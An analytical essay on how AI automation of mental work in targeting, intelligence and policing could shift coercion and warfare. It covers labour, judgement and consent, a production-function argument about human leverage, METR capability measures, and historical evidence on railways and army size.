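# How automating cognitive work could change coercion, mass violence and warfare

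## What cognitive work is, and how organised violence depends on it

Organised violence is force that people use together and under direction, as police services, armies, militias and criminal gangs do. It includes arrests and deportations as well as battles and massacres. Over the past two centuries, engines took over much of its physical work. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now taking over parts of its mental work, such as searching images, matching faces to names, drafting plans and recommending targets. How much this changes organised violence depends on what the mental work consists of, how many people do it, and what those people contribute besides their time.

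### The basic terms

Cognitive work produces information, judgements or plans. A taxi dispatcher does cognitive work when deciding which car goes to which customer. Physical work moves or alters things. Most jobs mix the two; a nurse, for example, reads a chart and then lifts a patient. Automation means that a machine does all or part of a task that a person used to do. A washing machine automates physical work, and a route-finding app automates the cognitive work of reading a map.

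Coercion is the use of force, or the threat of it, to make people or states act or refrain from acting. Drivers pay parking fines partly because a court can send someone to seize their property if they don't. States also coerce one another, for instance by blockading a port until the other side gives in. War is sustained armed fighting between organised sides, as in Ukraine after Russia's invasion. Mass violence is the deliberate killing or violent persecution of large numbers of people, mostly civilians. A militia that drives an ethnic group out of a district by burning houses and shooting those who stay commits mass violence, whether or not there is a war.

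### The tasks inside an arrest and an air strike

To arrest a burglary suspect, officers first collect statements and camera footage. A detective identifies the person in the footage, a supervisor decides whether the evidence is good enough, and a magistrate signs a warrant. Two constables then drive to an address and handcuff someone, and at the station a sergeant checks that they have brought in the right person. The drive and the handcuffing are the physical part, and even then the constables spend most of their effort looking, talking and deciding whether they need to use force.

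An air strike follows much the same order but involves far more people. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out the official sequence, which starts with the commander's objectives, because a building or a radar matters only for what it lets the enemy do. Analysts use intelligence from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals to study an enemy system, such as an air-defence network, and pick out the parts whose loss would matter. Other intelligence agencies check the evidence behind each proposed target. Staff then assess whether the target still matters and whether attacking it would be lawful, and put it on a target list, a restricted target list or a no-strike list.

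To choose the means of attack, specialists then estimate how likely a given weapon is to do the damage the commander wants. They also rank the targets, and the commander approves all or part of the list. Planners assign aircraft and send orders, and the flying unit checks the coordinates, angle of impact and fuse settings. Ground crews load the bombs, and an aircrew flies to the target and drops them. Analysts then study the damage and recommend whether to strike again.

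Nearly everything in that sequence except the loading, the flying and the explosion is mental work. It requires planners, intelligence analysts, military lawyers and advice from pilots. The headquarters that runs an air campaign has separate teams for tracking enemy forces, scheduling reconnaissance flights, writing guidance for the coming days and judging results. The U.S. Air Force also describes a quicker procedure for targets that appear too late for the regular plan. Doctrine describes how the work should be done, but a crew under pressure may do several of these tasks in minutes.

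### How few members of a force fight

Military writers call the ratio of combat troops to all other troops the tooth-to-tail ratio. In *The Other End of the Spear*, a study for the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, McGrath (2007) calculated it for the Army's large overseas deployments since 1917 by sorting units according to their main job. Combat troops include infantry, tank crews, artillery, attack aviation and combat engineers. Logistics troops provide supplies, repairs, transport and medical care. Life-support troops run the bases. Headquarters troops direct the others, and McGrath counts most signals and military intelligence units among them.

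| US Army deployment | Combat | Headquarters | Logistics and life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1918 | 53% | 8% | 39% |
| Western Europe, 1945 | 39% | 16% | 45% |
| Germany, 1974 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 30% | 28% | 42% |
| Iraq, 2005, with contractors and the base in Kuwait | 25% | 18% | 57% |

McGrath gives typical shares since 1945 of 32.5 percent combat, 34 percent logistics, 24.5 percent headquarters and 9 percent life support. These are only a rough guide, because they are midpoints between the highest and lowest values, scaled to add up to 100.

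The share of a force that counts as combat troops also depends heavily on who is included in the force. In January 2005 the US Army had 135,000 soldiers in Iraq, about 40 percent of them in combat elements. Including the roughly 58,000 civilian contractors who drove, cooked and repaired equipment lowers the share to 28 percent. Also including the roughly 30,000 troops at the supply base in Kuwait lowers it to a quarter. A unit's label doesn't always match what its members do on a given day, either. Supply troops in Iraq came under fire, and commanders everywhere assign infantrymen to chores.

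The picture is similar across the American armed services. The Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2021) puts about one-third of US military personnel in major combat units. An armoured brigade has about 4,040 soldiers of its own, but 16,330 counting its supporting units and its share of recruiting, training and administration. In the 2004 brigade design that McGrath examined, only 43 percent of the members were combat troops. If that share still holds for the brigade's own soldiers, around 1,700 of the 16,330 people, or about one in ten, have fighting as their main job, not counting any fighters in the supporting units.

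Aircraft with no pilot on board still need many people on the ground. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a squadron of twelve Reaper drones has 380 personnel of its own and 1,020 when support and overhead are included, or 85 per aircraft.

Only part of the tail does mental work. The tail includes truck drivers and cooks, while tank commanders, who mostly observe and decide, belong to the teeth. The headquarters column comes closest to counting the people who produce information. Its history is a reason to be wary of simple forecasts, because headquarters grew even as telephones, radios and computers made it much easier to pass on orders. In 1776 an American infantry regiment of 733 had a headquarters of 13, or under 2 percent. By 1974 headquarters made up 38 percent of the Army in Germany. The share has since fallen to 18 percent, partly because that total includes contractors;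 among soldiers inside Iraq it was 24 percent.

### Labour, judgement and consent

A traffic officer who stops a speeding car supplies labour, judgement and consent. The labour is the hours spent at the roadside. The judgement is deciding, for example, that a driver rushing to a hospital deserves a warning and another driver deserves a fine. The consent is the officer's willingness to enforce this law on these people, which the officer can withdraw. A speed camera replaces the hours of labour, uses a threshold that someone set in advance instead of the officer's judgement, and works without the officer's consent.

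Soldiers, police and officials supply the same things, and automation can affect each of them without the others.

Labour is the easiest to see. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and some of it was never seen. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes the problem in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an account of the US military's main AI-enabled targeting software. It quotes a 2022 estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. Analysts' time was the bottleneck, the scarcest input, which limits output however plentiful the others are. Software that picks out vehicles and people therefore saves wages and also lets the military use images that no one would otherwise have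 examined.

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) gives the most useful account of judgement. It splits any decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as whether the object under a net is a tank. Judgement means settling what matters and how much, such as what risk to a nearby family would be justified to destroy the tank. Industrial machinery took over much of the action, digital sensors and networks took over much of the data gathering, and machine learning is now taking over prediction.

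Goldfarb and Lindsay's main claim is that human judgement becomes more valuable as machines make prediction easier, just as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. Economists call a machine a substitute for human work when it makes that work less needed, and a complement when it makes that work more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to substitute for people where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics and administration. Where goals are clear but data are poor, they expect machines to make dangerous mistakes, such as firing on the wrong people. They expect intelligence and planning to need people and machines together, and strategy and command to stay with people because the data are poor and the aims are disputed.

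Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument has an exception that matters a great deal for coercion. If a commander can specify the judgement beforehand, one decision applies to any number of cases, and authority tends to be centralised. They think war seldom allows this, because the enemy changes the problem as soon as the machine gets good at it. That seems right for a contest between capable armies, but it is less reassuring when a government wants to detain everyone whose phone was near a demonstration. Such a rule is easy to write down, and a government that does not mind wrongly flagging people has little need of an officer who can tell a protester from a passer-by. Their essay also predates the present generation of AI, which can propose courses of action as well as label pictures, so the line between prediction and judgement is less clear than it looked in 2020.

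Consent gets less attention in this literature. Goldfarb and Lindsay touch on it when they list motivating subordinates among the essential tasks of command and conclude that AI cannot replace leadership. But commanders have to motivate people because people can refuse, stall, resign or talk to a journalist. Machines don't need motivating, so where they take over a task, the need for leadership may shrink along with the number of people to lead.

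Automating one person's task does not remove the need for consent from others in the chain, however. Someone still has to maintain the drone, load it, write its software and approve its use. These people are further from the victim and may know less about what they are helping to do, which could make them less likely to refuse. But they may also be few and hard to replace. The number of people in the chain is therefore a poor measure of how much their consent matters, since a refusal by ten irreplaceable engineers could stop more than a refusal by a thousand riflemen.

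### Decision-support systems, autonomous weapons and AI agents

A decision-support system gathers data and recommends options, while a person formally decides. It replaces labour but leaves consent with whoever approves the recommendation. How much judgement that person still exercises depends on how many recommendations arrive in an hour, what evidence comes with them, and whether anyone gets into trouble for rejecting one.

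The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have not agreed on an international definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes two related categories. With a human-supervised weapon, an operator can watch and halt an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as some guided missiles, attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has chosen. US policy does not prohibit any of these weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

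The categories depend as much on what people choose to let a weapon do as on what it can do. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but its operator makes the final call on an attack, so in practice it is semi-autonomous. Just Security also describes a case that the rules leave open, in which an operator sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then look for the tanks one by one, it is no longer obvious that a person chose the targets.

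AI agents are even harder to classify. Most run on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. With further training, such a model can answer questions, follow instructions and write documents and computer code. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as search, files and other software, which it uses to pursue a goal over many steps. Agents are general-purpose, so one that books travel and reconciles invoices for a company could also compile a list of addresses for a police raid. This range of uses makes agents available to people who could never build a targeting system.

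The US military is adopting them too. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for commanders, with human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". The targeting doctrine that the military had revised that April also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. On June 5 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update its autonomous-weapons directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. The case for this is strong, because an agent that drew up the target list, matched aircraft to it and wrote the orders would do the work of most of the people in an air campaign's headquarters, even though it fired nothing.

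## Whether replacing mental labour differs in kind from replacing physical labour

Engines took over most of the hauling and carrying in armies, yet armies still employ huge numbers of people. If AI repeats that pattern, some headquarters jobs will disappear, others will appear, and commanders will learn to work with AI agents as they once learned to work with railways and radio. But when engines took over the physical work, people moved into mental work, and it is hard to name another kind of work they could move to next. People have argued over which of these facts matters more since long before AI.

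### Babbage, Wiener and Leontief

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers, gave a chapter of *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) to the division of mental labour. His example was a French project of the 1790s, in which the engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the production of an enormous set of mathematical tables as a factory owner would. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people with a good knowledge of mathematics turned the formulas into simple steps, and sixty to eighty others did the adding and subtracting. Most of this last group knew no other arithmetic, and Babbage reported that they made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

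Babbage noted that an employer who splits up a job in this way can buy exactly the skill each part needs instead of paying a mathematician to add. He also saw that a machine could do the adding, and spent much of his life trying to build one. He expected it to replace the people at the bottom and give the mathematicians new problems to work on. A military headquarters has a similar structure, with a commander who sets aims, planners who turn them into tasks, and many analysts and clerks who work through the material.

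Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was gloomier. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) pointed out that no labourer with a pick and shovel could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected computers to devalue the brain in the same way, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". He thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive, as skilled carpenters had, but the average person would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for.

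In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) predicted that machines for low-level judgements would spread unevenly. He thought they would suit car makers and wholesale grocers, whose volume of business could repay the cost, but not the corner garage, where every job is different. He also thought that a new war would bring them into use at explosive speed.

The economist Wassily Leontief made the best-known comparison in 1983, when he wrote that the role of human workers would shrink as that of horses had after the tractor arrived. Horses had been useful to railways for sixty years, but this did not protect them from being replaced by later engines. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 20 million, while railways spread across the country and relied on horses to bring goods to the station. Then engines became small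 enough to pull a cart or a plough, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses were left.

Unlike horses, people own property, vote and can rebel, and these differences matter for politics. Whether people would keep these powers if their work lost value is a separate question from whether it will lose value.

### The case for a difference in kind

A lorry does the work of many porters, but it needs a driver, a mechanic and someone to decide where it should go. Engines complemented the work of all these people. Remotely piloted aircraft fit the same pattern, since a Reaper squadron still needs a large staff on the ground. If software can drive the lorry, diagnose its faults and plan its route, the remaining jobs, which may be few, are those that machines do worse than people and those that customers or commanders want a person to do anyway.

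Copying software is also much easier than training people. An army has to spend as long training a second intelligence analyst as it spent on the first, while an organisation with one trained model can run as many copies as it has computers for. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave an example when it released Claude Fable 5.2 in the autumn of 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an engineer asked the model to design an operating system, the basic software that runs a computer, and the model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop. Recruiting a general staff of more than 1,000 people would take years.

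Copies still cost money to run. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the median researcher at OpenAI used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, and the heaviest users $23,000 worth. These figures are based on list prices, which OpenAI does not pay, but they are far above a junior police analyst's daily wage.

Adding more copies can also bring diminishing returns. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measured this in the summer of 2026 with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, in which six models could each spend up to $10,000 on improving an entry that people had already refined. METR estimated that the agents achieved more than people for the same money only up to a certain budget, which ranged from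 nothing to $3,300 depending on the model. Stronger models have come out since, so the exact figures are already out of date.

AI's most distinctive feature is that it can help with its own development, whereas a tractor cannot design a better tractor. AI agents write code and run experiments for the companies that build AI. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that when a model does more of the research, the next model arrives sooner and then does a larger share. This loop is called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

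METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with a best guess of about 80 percent, and found that AI mostly helped researchers rather than working alone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's conclusions.

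This estimate is hard to check because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that rising spending and other inputs could instead explain much of the acceleration. Still, even the low end of METR's range would be unusual. Armies and police forces could benefit from the loop without having their own, since they can buy the models it produces.

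### The case for a difference of degree

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named the opposing position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products, which requires organisations to change how they work. Each stage can only happen so fast. Before a hospital can let a model that has passed an examination prescribe drugs, someone has to test it on patients, settle who is liable and retrain the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades, and more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

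Some of these limits are weaker in organised violence, because a secret police force doesn't need a patient's consent or an insurer's approval, and a government at war can suspend its own safety rules. Others are stronger, because an army may go twenty years without a battle in which to test a new system, while a company can test one on customers every day.

Another argument concerns tacit skill, which people have but cannot explain. For example, a sergeant may sense that a street is too quiet without being able to say why. For decades this was a good reason to doubt that computers could do such work, because programmers had to write down every rule. Machine learning has greatly weakened this argument, because a model can learn from examples instead of written rules, which is how computers came to recognise images and translate languages. But the model still needs examples, and there are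 far fewer examples of ambushes than of phone records.

Computers have also created work for people. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, notes that the computer industry grew by giving people more to do, from designing programs to repairing faults. The growth of American headquarters during the age of radio and computers fits this pattern. The pattern may not hold, though, when software can also design programs and repair faults.

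### The dispute as a formula

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with this production function:

Y = [a·M^r + (1 − a)·H^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, M is the amount of machine work and H is the amount of human work. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of machine work. The number r, which is at most 1, measures how easily machine work can replace human work. When r is 1, the two are interchangeable. When r is far below zero, adding more of one without the other adds little to output, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without wheels.

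Suppose a is 0.5 and M and H both start at 1, so output is also 1. Machine work then becomes a thousand times as plentiful while human work stays the same. If r = −1, output is 1 / (0.5/1,000 + 0.5), which is just under 2. More machine work could not raise it above 2, because the fixed amount of human work limits output. If r = 0.5, output is (0.5 × √1,000 + 0.5)², or about 266.

The same formula gives the value of one more unit of human work, and what would happen if everyone walked out.

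| r | Output when M = 1,000 | Value of one more unit of human work, compared with the start | Output lost if all people stop work, at the start | Output lost if all people stop work, when M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 4 times | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 266 | 16 times | 75% | 6% |
| 1 | 500.5 | unchanged | 50% | 0.1% |

The row for r = 0.5 is the most interesting for a study of coercion. Human work becomes sixteen times as valuable, so the machines complement it in the economist's sense. Yet a general strike, which would once have cut the organisation's output by three-quarters, now cuts it by 6 percent. People can be well paid and still have almost no power to stop what the organisation is doing. So even if AI makes human judgement more valuable, rulers may not go on depending on the people who supply it.

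A government may also want only as much policing as it had before. If r = −1, it could never cut its staff by more than half, however many machines it bought. If r = 0.5, four units of machine work would provide the same amount of policing with no staff.

Everything so far assumes that only people can do the work in H. If machines could do some of it too, raising its supply from 1 to 10, output would reach almost 20 even with r = −1. So someone who agrees that machines and people are strong complements today can still expect an enormous change if they think machines will take over the human part. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about the value of r and whether H can be automated.

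Neither question has a single answer. The value of r is probably high for sorting phone records and probably low for persuading village elders to change sides. The formula also counts all machine work as equally good, which leaves out the effort of checking it.

### Does cheap prediction make people matter more in war?

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that machine prediction raises the value of human judgement. In these terms, they are claiming that r is low and that judgement belongs permanently to H. Armies that adopt AI would, on their account, become more complicated, because they would need more people to manage data and settle disputed choices. Enemies would attack the data and the judgement, for instance by feeding false information to the machines or dividing the people in charge. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect friction and controversy instead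 of quick robotic victories.

Lindsay argues in a 2023 article that AI did so well in business because companies operate among stable institutions. Online shops have millions of similar transactions to learn from, shared technical standards, agreed measures of success and courts that enforce contracts. War provides few similar cases to learn from, and both sides try to deceive each other. Even people on the same side often disagree about what they are fighting for.

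He supports this with the case of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Parnas argued that nobody could write reliable software for such a system, because the designers could not know what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like. He also argued that nobody could test it under realistic conditions. In Vietnam, programmers had repaired military software in the field, but a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs. Better programming does not answer this objection, because even a perfect proof that a program meets its specification is of little use if the specification describes the wrong missiles.

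Lindsay also reviews eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed as favourable to machine learning. He finds that war makes only one of them easier to meet, the tolerance of errors. Some of the conditions matter less as models improve. One was that a task should not require long chains of reasoning that rely on common sense, but current models can reason at length. Another was that it should not require physical dexterity, but models are getting better at controlling robots. Other conditions depend on the situation in which a model is used. Good examples have to exist, the goal has to be clear, and the problem must not change too quickly. A stronger model can cope when these conditions are less fully met, but an enemy who changes tactics every week will still cause trouble.

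Lindsay's argument, like his earlier one with Goldfarb, is weaker outside battles between armies. A government monitoring its own citizens can draw on identity registers, phone companies and tax records, and it watches the same streets every day. Its police can repeat a task thousands of times and correct the system after each attempt. Lindsay expects armies, too, to use AI mostly where institutions are stable, and he warns of human suffering that goes unnoticed in long, limited conflicts. He also points out that armies adapt, so a drone swarm that could defeat today's infantry would face a different kind of infantry. Massacres are usually lopsided, unlike most wars between states, and civilians facing a militia have far less chance to adapt.

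A more basic objection is that newer AI systems do some of the judging themselves. Lindsay illustrates the difference between prediction and judgement with a weather forecast. A machine can give the probability of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet. Judgement here includes both having a preference and applying it. Once a traveller has told an assistant that she hates getting wet, it can make the umbrella decision for her. Language models can apply a stated preference to cases that nobody listed in advance, which older software could not do. Wiener made a similar distinction in 1950 between "know-how", the ability to achieve a purpose, and "know-what", the choice of the purpose.

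The distinction matters because armies and police forces need very few people to choose their purposes and a great many to apply them. Officers have discretion mainly because their superiors can't foresee every situation. If a model can fill in what an order left out, it takes over that discretion, and officers lose a common opportunity to go easy on someone. Human judgement could then be as important as Goldfarb and Lindsay believe even if only a ruler and a dozen advisers exercised it.

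Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) summarises OpenAI's account of how it built two of its models, which gives some evidence of how far AI has moved into judgement. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, researchers on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers at the same stage said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people. These are a few recollections from a company that sells the product, but they do show AI's role in developing ideas growing within two months.

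### How well AI does at real work

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that it is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, most of which are in software.

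The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

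The tasks are a bigger problem. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are unrealistic, and quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring of its original set reduces the need for "sensible value judgments". The tasks also involved no one to cooperate or compete with, and few of them punished mistakes. An air campaign requires value judgments, involves both cooperation and competition, and punishes mistakes.

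METR has since added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did poorly on them. It asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised. The gap probably exists because developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can check the answer, which is seldom possible when success is vaguely defined or takes months to show.

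Figures from daily work are lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. TechRadar gives the October figure as 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. This suggests that agents have even odds of completing tasks that take a person a few hours, compared with 27 hours in METR's results. Part of the difference may be that METR timed skilled outsiders, who work more slowly than experts who know the code. Some of OpenAI's improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents.

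Naam calculates that requiring success four times out of five limits the tasks to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. A police force that needs dependable work would have to keep people supervising the machines, but one that can discard bad results would not.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 percent of assignments to monitor a training run, 35 percent of those to launch one, and 25 percent of those to write the software that serves models to users. Monitoring a computer process is far simpler than monitoring a crowd, but both jobs consist of watching a stream of data for signs of trouble, and failing to notice something takes the watcher little effort. The value of r may well be higher for watching than for building.

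Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI had done, and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

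METR's trend is good evidence that M is growing very fast and that the growth now includes long, complicated projects. It supports the case for a difference in kind most strongly for work whose results are easy to check, such as breaking into a computer. Hong's results support Goldfarb and Lindsay for work that is worthless unless every part is good. If a machine gets four-fifths of an intelligence assessment right, but a person has to reread all of it to find the mistakes, the machine has saved much less than four-fifths of the labour.

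How much this protects anyone depends on the standard the user sets. Epoch would not publish a report at 82 percent of its usual quality, but a regime compiling a list of suspected opponents might accept far worse. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so the regime could not easily fix the errors by having one copy of a model check another.

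## How many people armies need, and what rulers concede to get them

Machines have sometimes increased the number of soldiers states use and sometimes reduced it. Railways let states raise far larger armies in the nineteenth century than before, and guided weapons let them fight with fewer people in the late twentieth. The number of soldiers a state needs also affects its politics. Many historians and economists think rulers gave ordinary people votes and a share of the country's wealth partly to get them to fight. A state that can fight without them may have less reason to maintain those concessions.

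### Railways and the mass army

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) presents data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The data include each country only for the years it ranked as a great power, so Sweden drops out after 1721 and the United States enters in 1898. The two main measures are the size of the armed forces and the military participation rate, the share of the population serving in them.

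Before railways, food limited the size of armies. Supplies had to follow the soldiers by wagon, and the horses pulling the wagons also needed a lot of food. Armies therefore took food from the land they crossed. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Railways could feed millions of men far from home, and the telegraph let generals command them. France was the first country to make major use of railways in a war, during its Italian campaign of 1859.

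The average force of a great power at war grew from 95,000 in the seventeenth century to 180,000 in the eighteenth, 482,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. Populations also grew, so the share of the population in the military stayed between 1.6 and 1.8 percent for the first three centuries, then roughly doubled to 3.4 percent in the twentieth.

To find out when the change came, Onorato and colleagues fitted this equation to 443 cases of a great power in a year of war:

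Army size = the country's own level + a·(after 1789) + b·(after 1859) + c·(after 1970) + error

Each bracket equals 0 before the named year and 1 from that year onwards, so a, b and c measure how much armies grew or shrank at each date. The French Revolution began in 1789, and cruise missiles, which steer themselves to distant targets, had become practical by about 1970. A second version of the equation adds the length of each country's railways and whether it had cruise missiles. The results below are from the paper's July 2013 revision, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

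| Change after | Army size | Army size, allowing for railways and missiles | Participation rate, in percentage points | Participation rate, allowing for railways and missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1789 | −24,000 | +97,000 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| 1859 | +2,031,000* | +219,000 | +2.1* | +1.2* |
| 1970 | −1,166,000* | +353,000 | −2.0* | −0.3 |

Armies grew by about two million after 1859 and shrank by more than a million after 1970. After controlling for railways and missiles, the differences in army size between these periods are no longer significant, as we would expect if the technologies caused them. Railways explain the participation rate less well, because more than half of its rise after 1859 remains after controlling for them.

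The lack of a jump in 1789 counts against the popular explanation that revolutionary France invented the mass army by turning subjects into patriots. In 1793 the revolutionaries declared that anyone could be made to serve. The French army reached 732,000 the next year, double its size in 1747, but this was only 2.7 percent of the population, and the share fell to 1.7 percent a year later. Napoleon went back to letting rich men pay someone to take their place. By 1918 the French army was 6.6 times as large as in 1812, and more than 15 percent of the population was serving.

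Nationalism seems to have mattered more once railways could carry food to the extra recruits. Onorato and colleagues used literacy as a rough measure of nationalism, because states teach national loyalty largely in schools. In most versions of their test, literacy did more to raise army size and military participation where railways were extensive.

### Whether railways were the cause

An extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjusting for population, income, literacy, democracy and trends over time. But governments planning a big war might have built railways to fight it, in which case the plans would have caused both the railways and the larger armies.

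Onorato and colleagues respond by citing Dan Bogart's research on railways between 1860 and 1912. Bogart found that governments facing military threats tended to take over their railways, but nationalised networks then grew more slowly than private ones. In 1900, private owners still held 74 percent of the track in the countries he studied.

A draft from February 2012 includes a more direct check, an instrumental-variable test. This requires something that affected how much track a great power had but could not have affected its army in any other way. Onorato and colleagues chose the density of railways in nearby countries that were not great powers, such as Belgium and Switzerland for the European powers, and Canada and Mexico for the United States. Railway technology spread across borders, so a country whose neighbours had many railways tended to have more itself. The neighbours did not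 build their railways to help the great power raise an army. Onorato and colleagues first predicted each great power's track from its neighbours' railways, then compared army sizes with the predicted track rather than the actual track, which excludes any lines that a government built for its own war plans.

The effect grew to between 70,000 and 75,000 soldiers per 1,000 kilometres. But the effect on the participation rate became six or seven times as large as in the simple comparison, which is suspicious. Neighbouring countries industrialised at about the same time, so the neighbours' railways may partly reflect industry in general, which also helped to sustain big armies through steelworks and canned food.

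The 2013 revision leaves this test out and compares the British army with the British navy. Between 1813 and 1917 the number of sailors grew by a little over 150 percent and the number of soldiers by 1,231 percent. Britain had become much richer, which could have enlarged both forces, but railways were far more useful to the army. The First World War may also have required more soldiers per sailor than the war against Napoleon. In a wider sample of 60 countries since 1816, an extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with only 7,000 to 11,000 more soldiers. Railways very probably made armies larger, but nobody can say very precisely by how much.

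### Why armies shrank again

The evidence on guided weapons is thinner, partly because great powers have fought few wars since 1970. In the simple comparison, having cruise missiles was associated with about 430,000 fewer soldiers. After adjustments, the figure was between 3.3 and 3.7 million fewer, and an estimate that changes this much probably doesn't reflect missiles alone. The association also disappears if the two world wars are left out. Onorato and colleagues got similar results when they replaced cruise missiles with nuclear weapons, so cruise missiles are best treated as a marker for a whole generation of long-range weapons.

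Adams (2024), in *The rise and fall of armies*, attributes the same rise and fall to economic growth. A poor country needs most of its people to farm. As farming becomes more productive, the state can take more of them for the army. When the country grows richer still, each soldier would have produced more as a civilian, so the state buys equipment instead. Adams estimates the elasticity of substitution between soldiers and equipment at 1.15 to 1.24, which means equipment could replace soldiers, but not easily. This corresponds to an r of about 0.13 to 0.19 in the production function for machine and human work.

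On either account, mechanisation sometimes favoured larger armies and sometimes smaller ones. Railways removed a bottleneck in supply, so a state could use more soldiers. Missiles took over the delivery of explosives, which soldiers had done themselves, so fewer soldiers were needed for it. AI's effect on army size should also depend on which tasks it takes over. Software that finds and hits targets could let a state send fewer people, while software that plans convoys and schedules repairs could let it keep more of them in the field, at least where command and supply limit the numbers.

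### Ukraine's drones and its shortage of infantry

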